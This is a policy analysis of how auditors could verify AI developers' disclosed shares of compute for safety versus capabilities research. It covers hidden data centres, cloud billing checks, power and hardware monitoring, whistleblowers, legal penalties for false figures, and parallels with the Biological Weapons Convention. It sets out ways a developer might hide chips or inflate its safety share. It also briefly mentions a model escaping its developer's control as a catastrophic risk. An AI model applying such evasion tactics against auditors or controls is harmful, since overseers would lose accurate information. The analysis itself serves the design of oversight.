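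Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Methods for counting chip-hours should go out of date more slowly than tests of a model's behaviour, but classifying jobs will probably remain difficult because researchers and their AI agents keep inventing new kinds of experiment.

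Developers may object more strongly to the loss of secrecy. Broad percentages reveal little about how a company's research works, but the auditor would need to look at code, data and conversations. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helped readers judge how much they had to take on trust.

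A VCAD audit could avoid some of this difficulty. The public descriptions would cover only projects that supposedly do little for capabilities, so competitors should learn little from them. If a developer insisted that such a description would help its rivals, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the project was labelled correctly. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see more sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

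*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more technical solution, in which network taps would send information about the developer's jobs to a closed computing environment. That environment would release only a disclosure in a format both sides had agreed on. Neither side would have to trust any single digital part of the system, because other parts would repeat and cross-check its calculations. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the evidence for it, might eventually replace these checks. Such a system could protect secrets much better than a visiting auditor could, but it would still need a rule for classifying jobs, and people might have to classify the ambiguous ones.

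Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures, including the distribution of compute, in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. This would protect each company's plans, but the public could not compare companies or hold any of them to a promise.

Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the percentage. Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't misclassifying capabilities work or doing research on outside compute. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure the statement was true before publishing it. Such a statement would do less to restrain executives who intended to deceive.

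A developer could also raise its safety share without mislabeling any work. To meet a required minimum, it could run the same safety experiment a hundred times, or use a huge model where a small one would do. The log would be accurate, so an auditor who checked only the labels would have to approve it. The auditor might spot the waste if the project descriptions included each project's research question and the reason it needed so many chips. Staff-time figures could help too. If safety's share of chip-hours doubled while safety researchers' hours stayed the same, the auditor would have reason to investigate.

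## How an auditor could find work that was never declared

The total of 336 million chip-hours that a log is checked against is calculated from the developer's own statement that it has a million H100 equivalents. If the developer has another 200,000 in a building it never mentioned, the log will still match that total, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the log.

The size of the omission matters a great deal. Suppose the hidden chips do nothing but capabilities research. If s is the declared safety share of research compute, and u is the hidden compute as a fraction of the declared research compute, then

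true safety share = s / (1 + u)

The table applies this to a developer that declares 600,000 H100 equivalents for research and a safety share of 6 percent. The assumed rent is $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu used. The assumed power draw is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply.

| Hidden H100 equivalents | True safety share | Rent per year | Power |
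|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5.9% | $105 million | 7 megawatts |
| 60,000 | 5.5% | $1.1 billion | 65 megawatts |
| 200,000 | 4.5% | $3.5 billion | 220 megawatts |
| 600,000 | 3.0% | $10.5 billion | 650 megawatts |

Hiding a few thousand chips would hardly change the share. To halve it, the developer would have to hide as many chips as it declares for research, and pay more than $10 billion a year for them. It would also have to buy the chips, space and electricity from other companies, which keep their own records.

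### Known and hidden data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the job of checking large-scale AI work into three parts. It defines large-scale work as thousands of chips running for several months. The auditor must check that the declared uses are accurate and follow the rules, which is the purpose of auditing the log. The auditor must also check that nothing else ran in the declared data centres, and that the developer has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

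Baker and colleagues reason that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a developer that wants to hide work will choose the place where it is least likely to be caught. If an auditor has a 90 percent chance of noticing hidden work in a known data centre but a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a developer that knows these odds has about a 20 percent chance of being caught. The developer could also hide a little work in each place, so the auditor could investigate discrepancies in each place that would be too small to matter on their own.

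Compute is easier to account for than the other things AI research needs, because electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up very little physical space. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is measurable and that few companies have enough of it, which limits the number of places to check.

### Purchase and inventory records

Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold and to whom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which national authorities would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. The authorities would then compare the sales with the data centres that companies had declared. An auditor could do the same for a single developer if the developer's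 suppliers agreed.

To find chips missing from the developer's inventory, an auditor has to pick chips from the suppliers' delivery records and look for each one in the inventory. If 5 percent of the delivered chips are missing from it, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Picking chips from the inventory and finding them in the data centre shows only that the listed chips are there.

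The auditor can also trace payments. A hidden stock of 60,000 chips would cost $1.1 billion a year, and someone has to receive that money. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits only as a supplement to stronger checks, because a determined cheat can forge documents. But a publicly traded company would also have to fool its financial auditors, and spending that large would be hard to disguise.

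Sales records are available now, though they are a poor guide to where chips end up after resale. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many hidden chips would ruin any estimate of a developer's safety share. Hiding on that scale is less likely at an American developer, which can buy chips legally and would be hiding them only from an auditor.

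Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Chips already in use would be harder to include. Tavenner reports growing interest among US policymakers in location verification, or technical methods for finding out where a chip physically is.

An inventory shows how many chips a developer has, what kinds they are, and where they are. Competitors would like to know this, but Baker and colleagues consider it less sensitive than records of what the chips did, which can include the models and algorithms themselves.

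### Cloud providers as witnesses

Many developers rent much of their compute, in which case the chipmaker's records show the cloud provider as the buyer. The provider has to know how much each customer used to bill them. An auditor could ask every provider to confirm the developer's total directly, much as financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm its balance. If a developer had declared 100 million rented chip-hours and its providers had billed it for 130 million, the auditor would know that the declaration was incomplete without inspecting any jobs.

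This needs no new technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies already log their compute by project, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give cloud customers tools to do this. The check also exposes very little, because the provider already knows the total and the auditor doesn't need to see any code. The auditor would have to keep each provider's figures secret from the other providers, since some providers compete with the developers they serve.

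A cloud provider can confirm only the computing power it sold. If the developer also rents from a small provider that the auditor hasn't heard of, or through another company, the auditor would have to find this out from the developer's payments. Some providers also have a financial interest in their customers. Google and Amazon, for example, have invested in Anthropic, though they would be taking a considerable legal risk if they lied to an auditor on its behalf.

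Google, Meta and SpaceX own large data centres, and no outside provider can vouch for what happens there. Google also designs many of its own chips, so Nvidia's sales records would cover only some of the chips it uses. For these companies, an auditor would have to rely more on manufacturers' records, site visits and electricity use.

### Electricity use

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and is visible from space. The proposal discusses inspecting every aluminium smelter in case a state has secretly turned one into a data centre. An auditor looking for undeclared work at a single company could start with its electricity bills.

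Hidden chips are harder to notice if they share a building with declared ones. A million H100 equivalents might draw 1.1 gigawatts, and another 60,000 would add only 6 percent to that. The auditor could easily mistake the increase for inefficient cooling. Walking through the building and counting the racks might work better than measuring power.

Power use can also help uncover undeclared jobs on declared chips. Baker and colleagues describe three signs: the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use looks wrong. Suppose a developer logs a training run as 96,000 chip-hours, but the auditor calculates that it should have needed only 64,000. The other 32,000 may have gone to a hidden experiment.

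A gap between declared and actual computing may also have an innocent explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. It rates the feasibility of this kind of accounting as medium. An auditor would need to allow for repeated calculations to avoid accusing honest developers, but would also need to check them, because a dishonest developer could otherwise use them to explain away a third of its computing.

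Electricity meters are a mature technology, but the finer measurements are still experimental. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor needed a recording of every kind of permitted work. When the recording left out idling, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. An auditor would at least notice such a failure, but a developer that kept inventing new kinds of experiment would constantly need new recordings.

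Precise measurements might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. A sensor inside the data centre could be used for spying or sabotage, so the developer would want to inspect it first, whereas a monthly electricity total reveals little beyond the size of the operation.

### Hardware that reports its own work

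AI chips could record the jobs they run. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code, data and model the job used. A developer that couldn't alter the software couldn't delete a certificate or avoid creating one.

An auditor would learn more from these certificates than from any of the other checks, so the certificates could also expose the most secrets. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that exposure. The developer supplies encrypted data, the chip runs a test that both sides have approved, and the auditor receives only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used an early version of this method to run safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic.

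The developer physically controls the chips, and hardware security has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module certified to a high security level. Flaws in a chip's design usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, which an auditor can compare with the declared jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out designs for devices that include a dedicated processor and a secure enclosure, and describes how they could count operations across many chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for a data centre operator to prove that no undeclared work ran there. The most thorough taps would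 require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware around the chips.

A tap can't reveal a data centre if nobody has installed a tap there. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that would slow down or stop without regular approval, which would make a hidden data centre useless. But whoever gave the approval could shut down a company's computing by withholding it, so the researchers suggest requiring several parties to agree to any such action.

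None of this is ready for routine audits. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, power sensors and related methods. In December, David (in Somerville) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. He describes himself as a non-expert, but Baker and colleagues also found in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against serious attacks.

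An auditor who trusts the chipmaker can estimate compute use from the performance counters already in AI chips, which measure how hard the chips are working. Baker and colleagues note that outside power sensors are unnecessary for this estimate if the auditor trusts the counters.

### Employees who know

The best evidence that OpenAI's alignment team never received the promised compute came from people who knew the team's work and talked to Kahn. Employees can reveal a hidden data centre, an undeclared job in a known one, or a false label, so they can help with every part of the audit.

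Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people who knew about a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because real employees influence one another and a company would choose people it trusted for secret work.

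Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their company has declared and meet auditors regularly in person. A safety researcher who knows how many chips her team received might notice that the declared figure is far too high. Auditors could also interview employees who haven't come forward, since a group of people may struggle to tell the same false story convincingly. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree on a narrow set of questions in advance.

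These methods are ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work. They may become less effective as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know about each project. One possible countermeasure that Baker and colleagues mention is to require AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

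### Gaps that chip counts cannot close

A developer can benefit from research that ran on somebody else's chips. For example, it might pay another firm to produce training data or run experiments, and receive only the results. Larsen and Dean rank this with mislabelled work among their main worries. The omission may be accidental, because the team that buys a dataset may not think of it as compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project has used. To apply that to outside work, an auditor would have to read contracts and ask suppliers for estimates, since the developer's own logs would not record that compute.

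Research could also go undeclared if the developer's staff, or people working with them, did it through an ordinary customer account, because it would appear in the log as serving customers. Lifland argues that auditors would need to distinguish internal from external use, and make sure that models deployed to customers weren't doing AI research whose results came back to the company. In Larsen and Dean's example of a developer that has slowed down, customers use 51 percent of its compute. If a tenth of that were the company's own capabilities research, the reported capabilities share would be about 5 percentage points too low. Auditors could look for accounts linked to the developer, but some customers' conversations won't be in the log.

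Some valuable ideas need hardly any compute. A researcher may think of a better training method and test it in an hour on a few chips. Even a perfect inventory of chips would not reveal this work, though the published figure would still be accurate as a share of compute.

### Cooperating companies and hostile states

Much of the research on verification concerns agreements between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Baker and colleagues assume that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI companies may all be colluding to deceive the auditor on their government's orders. Under that assumption, a supplier's invoice is very weak evidence.

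An American developer may want to cheat, but it can't order Nvidia, Amazon and the electricity company to falsify their records, so an auditor doesn't usually have to assume that they have. A "cooperating company" here means one that gives the auditor access, whether or not it is honest.

| What the auditor needs to know | Cooperating company | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Suppliers' records, payments and site visits | Tracking from the factory, satellite images and intelligence |
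| What known chips did | The company's logs, providers' bills and the chips' own counters | Taps and sensors that both sides have inspected |
| What insiders know | Confidential reports and interviews | The same, but the government may punish people who talk |

A claim about a developer's safety share generally needs only the checks in the middle column, because a small hidden cluster barely changes that share. A ceiling on capabilities research requires stricter checks. Suppose a developer declares that 25 percent of its compute goes to safety and 15 percent to capabilities, but it also has hidden chips equal to 6 percent of the declared total and uses them for capabilities. Its true safety share is 23.6 percent, fairly close to the declared figure, but its true capabilities share is almost 20 percent, about a third more than it declared.

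If the law set a minimum share of research compute for safety, small omissions would matter more for companies near that minimum. Suppose the minimum were 25 percent. A company that declared 30 percent would be breaking the law only if its hidden research compute exceeded 20 percent of its declared research compute. For a company that declared 25.5 percent, the threshold would be 2 percent. A regulator could require more thorough checks of companies that only just met the minimum.

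Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that US AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Counting chips would be an addition to the auditors' job, but Nvidia's sales records would be a good place to start, since Nvidia is taking part in the same effort as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

If the United States and China agreed on a minimum safety share, each would need the much stronger checks in the last column. For now they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, satellites and intelligence. These might reveal a large hidden data centre, but would do little to show whether the chips in a known one were being used for safety research.

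## What the law requires and what a false statement costs

No law in force in California or the European Union requires a frontier developer to disclose how it divides its research between safety and capabilities, nor does any law taking effect in New York or Illinois in January 2027. But a developer that voluntarily publishes a figure can break several laws if the figure is false.

A developer is much easier to punish for inventing a figure than for counting generously. Suppose it announces that 20 percent of its research compute goes to safety when its records show 6 percent. It may have invented the 20 percent, or it may have added 14 percent of mixed-purpose work to 6 percent of narrow safety work without telling anyone.

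### Four sets of rules

The American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In the EU, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accompanies the AI Act and covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

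| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Published | Risk framework, report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of similar documents, where needed to manage risk |
| Reported to officials | Serious incidents, risks from internal use | Same | Same | Serious incidents, full model reports, records on request |
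| Who checks | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general and a new state office | Independent auditor and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Employee protection in these texts | Staff who handle serious risks | None | Similar to California | Code treats non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture |

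The main duties in the state laws fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must describe how they manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a weapon, commit a serious crime without human supervision, or escape its developer's control. The required topics include cybersecurity, outside assessments and the use of models inside the company, but not the resources that go to safety research.

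*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that California and New York make developers follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. A developer could promise safety researchers "adequate" compute in its plan and probably comply by giving them almost any share.

New York's law could become more demanding without another legislative vote. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. A requirement to disclose how research effort is split seems to qualify, although developers might challenge it in court or try to redact the figures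 as a trade secret. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, but its listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts.

Illinois comes closest to requiring an audit like the one Larsen and Dean propose. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state is the first to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the framework rules and a ban on false statements. An auditor could therefore question a published safety share, but the law doesn't require the auditor to add up chip-hours.

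The EU code is the only one of the four texts that deals directly with resources for managing risk. Companies that sign it agree that their boards or similar bodies will oversee the people, money, information and compute given to those responsible for managing systemic risks, the most serious dangers from their models. The resources must be appropriate to the risks, but the code sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to publish a figure. The staff it covers would include a risk officer but might not include a safety researcher studying how to control much more capable future systems.

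The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. But signatories must be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk management, which might include how much compute the risk teams received. They must also report some results of capabilities research, such as new ways to train models more efficiently, if these change the risks. The AI Office could learn a good deal about a company's research without being told what share of it goes to safety.

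### The 20 percent figure under these rules

All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer that invented its 20 percent figure couldn't use the exemption, but it could argue that the ban doesn't apply, because "safety" can include work to stop a chatbot from insulting people or giving bad medical advice, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

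The developer that counted generously has a better defence. Researchers disagree about how to classify mixed-purpose work, so its method may have been reasonable. An attorney general would probably need internal messages showing that executives chose the definition to reach 20 percent.

Larsen and Dean recommend that companies first publish their compute disclosures as part of the framework that California requires. This would greatly weaken the first defence, because the law prohibits large developers from making false statements about how they carry out their frameworks. Defining safety research in the framework would weaken the second defence too. California also requires a published justification within 30 days of any material change to a framework. A company that reported every twoweeks might therefore prefer to put the definition and the promise to publish in the framework, and the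 figures in a separate document.

The fines would be small relative to a frontier developer's spending. Anthropic spent $1 million on compute about every 23 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. If a developer repeated a false figure every two weeks for a year, and a court treated each statement as a separate violation, the maximum total fine would be $26 million in California and $76 million in New York or Illinois. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption.

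European fines can be much larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The Commission's *Article 101*, an official copy of the rules on fines, covers providers that intentionally or negligently give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A fine of three percent of Anthropic's estimated 2025 revenue would be about $135 million.

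This rule covers what a developer tells the Commission, not the public. A developer could announce 20 percent, answer a formal request with 6 percent, and avoid a fine for misleading answers. If it repeated an invented 20 percent to the Commission, it would be in serious trouble. If the 20 percent came from a generous count instead, the outcome would depend largely on the wording of the request. If the Commission asked only for "safety research", the developer could defend 20 percent, though the Commission might call the answer incomplete. If the request excluded mixed-purpose work, 20 percent would be wrong.

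Developers might also dispute whether the Commission can ask for this information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's power to demand technical documentation, model reports and other compliance material, but these don't obviously include a research budget. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. An exception for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market might exclude them.

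### When the figure is in a securities filing

Larsen and Dean want companies to move their compute disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with "real liability", such as their financial disclosures. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 made this a realistic option. American law already banned fraud in private share sales, but a listed company must also publish regular reports certified by its chief executive and chief financial officer, and many more people can sue if its statements mislead the market.

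The strictest rules apply to the registration statement, which a company files before a public offering. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company if this document contained a false statement of material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later filings, investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused them to lose money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring a case without showing that anyone lost money.

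Rule 10b-5 can also apply to a blog post that investors rely on, so a listed company can't escape liability just by leaving its safety share out of its filings. A filing adds the executives' certification and usually a more careful internal review, but no independent check of the safety share, because the financial auditor's opinion covers the accounts.

If the developer put its invented 20 percent in a registration statement, it would probably argue that the error didn't matter to investors. The sums could be large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 60 percent of that went to research, a 14-point error would misdescribe the use of about $840 million in three months. But the company's total costs would be the same with either figure, and some investors might be pleased that more of the money went to making better products.

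Investors can recover damages only if they lost money. If a company sold $50 billion of shares, and correcting a false statement alone pushed their price 2 percent below the offering price, buyers could claim up to $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Securities law is therefore a weak deterrent against a lie that endangers the public without lowering the share price.

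The generous count might qualify as an opinion about how to classify research. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that filed only the 20 percent figure would therefore take a risk, especially if its staff had also calculated the 6 percent figure. It could remove most of that risk by publishing both figures and explaining the difference.

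### Claims made to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices whether or not a company is listed on a stock exchange. It considers a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

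Suppose the developer advertises its chatbot with the 20 percent figure. The FTC could demand the records behind the figure, and a developer that made it up would have none. The developer could reply that people choose a chatbot for its answers rather than its maker's research budget. That argument would be awkward for a company that had paid to advertise the figure, but more convincing if the figure had appeared only in a technical report that few customers read.

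The vagueness of "safety" protects the developer less here than under the state AI laws. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the FTC holds the company responsible for the false one. Some customers would probably take "20 percent for safety" to mean work done mainly for safety, so the generous count would mislead them. The FTC's guidance on environmental advertising similarly warns companies against broad claims such as "eco-friendly" that don't specify the benefit.

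But a first violation usually leads to an order to stop rather than a large fine. Breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. Consumers can't sue under the federal law, though many states have consumer-protection laws that let them sue.

### Employees who report a false figure

A false safety share might remain secret unless an employee reported it. California and Illinois give special protection to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious AI incidents. A safety researcher would often qualify, but an engineer who runs the software that assigns jobs to chips might not, even though that engineer could know the true split better than anyone. California preserves its general whistleblower protections for employees who don't qualify. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law to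 ban retaliation against employees who report violations of its AI law in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The special protections cover reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. They don't mention journalists or outside auditors, so they wouldn't clearly cover people like Kahn's sources, who told a reporter about OpenAI's alignment team. They also leave out an employee who tells the company's auditor that a supposed safety project was really capabilities research. A law that depended on audited compute disclosures would need to protect employees who report to auditors.

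California law makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation case. Once the employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company and send those who do monthly updates on the investigation.

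The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general law. In the EU, the code of practice lists non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, but the whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Listing on a stock exchange may do more for potential whistleblowers than any of the AI laws. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, whatever their job. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An engineer who runs the job-scheduling software at a listed company would therefore have protection and a financial reason to report a filing that misstates the share of research effort spent on safety, but only if the error is important to investors,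 which an engineer may find hard to judge.

### Truth or silence

None of these laws punishes a developer for not publishing its safety share. Developers also have commercial reasons not to disclose this, besides wanting to hide their plans from rivals. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a visible shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research.

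Liability gives honest developers another reason not to publish a figure if they can't be sure how a court will interpret "safety". Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that reporting that 20 percent of its research goes to safety is worth $20 million to a developer because it attracts customers and researchers. A developer that made up the figure has a 50 percent chance of being penalized, while one that calculated it honestly has a 5 percent chance because a court might reject its definition.

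| Penalty | Expected cost if honest | Expected cost if lying | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $500,000 | Both |
| $100 million | $5 million | $50 million | Only the honest developer |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $500 million | Neither |

Small penalties don't stop dishonest developers from publishing, while very large ones stop honest developers too. A clearer definition makes large penalties more useful because it reduces an honest developer's chance of losing. If that chance fell to 0.5 percent, the expected cost of a $1 billion penalty would be $5 million, and the developer would publish. The fines in the American state laws look more like those in the first row. Securities lawsuits could reach the level in the third row, but only if investors lost a great deal of money.

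The good-faith exemptions in the state laws should reassure honest developers, but they also protect many generous counts of research effort. A clear definition of mixed-purpose work would be better, because honest developers would then need the exemptions less often.

Disclosures so far provide little evidence. Anthropic published its 6 percent figure about two months before it listed its shares, and left mixed-purpose work out of the total. A company worried about lawsuits might well choose such a cautious figure. But Anthropic may have thought it was the most accurate one, and one company's choice isn't enough to tell how liability affects the others.

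Developers can also replace numbers with vague language. American courts usually dismiss claims based on general praise, such as a company's statement that it takes safety very seriously, because reasonable investors wouldn't rely on such praise. Amodei's phrase "a substantial fraction" would be much harder to prove false than 20 percent. If only precise statements carry legal risk, companies may make fewer of them, and readers could learn less than they would from a generous figure with a published method.

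If the law required disclosure, developers could no longer stay silent. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing broad summaries and giving regulators the sensitive details in confidence, which would answer many of the commercial objections. New York's new office could try this if its rulemaking power extends that far, but it would first have to define safety research. Otherwise each developer could choose the definition that gave it the highest safety share, and one that reported 6 percent under a strict definition would look worse than competitors that had counted their mixed-purpose work.

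## How states declare their biological research under the Biological Weapons Convention

States have declared research of uncertain purpose for far longer than AI developers have. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories since 1987 and about their biodefence programmes since 1992.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. States could still develop, produce and stockpile them, as the security nonprofit NTI notes in *The INTENT Framework* (2025). The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972, closed those gaps. Its 189 members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025).

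The treaty's first article bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms or machines. A list would have gone out of date as biologists learned to alter microbes, and it would have outlawed a good deal of medicine. In 1942 and 1943, for example, British scientists at Porton Down made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax spores as a weapon against enemy livestock, and a public health centre there later made anthrax vaccine. Both needed anthrax bacteria, so a ban on the organism would also have stopped the vaccine.

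The quantity of an organism can indicate its purpose. Making a vaccine, for example, doesn't require five million infected cattle cakes. But a great deal of research can be done with a small amount. The convention's first article doesn't mention research, so scientists may study what makes a bacterium deadly if they hold it for a peaceful purpose.

Lentzos (2016) argues in *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* that biodefence is where permitted work can most easily cross into prohibited work, by accident or on purpose. Another state can also mistake a lawful programme for a weapons programme and use it to justify starting its own.

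The negotiators left out routine inspections partly because the Soviet Union opposed letting inspectors onto its territory. Western governments doubted that inspections would work, because a weapons programme could use much the same equipment as a vaccine factory and quickly grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Governments also seemed to give up little by accepting an unverified ban. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a country with nuclear weapons had little military need for biological ones. A British draft from that year would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the final text only lets members complain to the Security Council.

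### From four measures to six forms

Without inspections, members had no routine way to settle suspicions. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States suspected that the spores had come from a weapons facility. At a review conference in 1986, members agreed to exchange information "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The exchange would cover high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. A meeting of experts worked out the details in April 1987.

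The 1991 review conference greatly expanded these confidence-building measures by adding declarations of biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons and defence programmes, and vaccine factories. In 2006 members agreed to exchange returns electronically and set up a small support unit to handle them. In 2011 they dropped the form on scientific contacts, shortened the one on outbreaks, and revised the ones on laboratories and laws. They have not changed the forms since. Most of the design dates from 1991, four years before scientists published the first complete bacterial genome.

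Returns under the confidence-building measures (CBMs) are due by 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year. Members disagree about whether they have to submit them. The treaty doesn't mention CBMs, but the 1986 conference decided by consensus that members "are to implement" them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) concludes that participation is a requirement. Later conferences only urged or called on members to take part, and a state that sends nothing faces no penalty.

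In August 2025 the support unit's chief told a meeting that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" (United Nations, 2025, transcript). In arms control, "declaration" often means a statement that a state must make under a treaty and that others may check. *Verifying BWC Primer* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes verification as a structured and systematic way to increase assurance that states are complying. CBMs provide information that could help with this, but no one is responsible for checking it.

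The official responsible for a country's return compiles it largely by writing to other people in the same government. UNODA advises the official to send letters, call a meeting of ministries in January and have a full draft ready by mid-March. It also suggests searching the internet for laboratories. According to the support unit, many of these officials have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries, so an honest return may still be incomplete.

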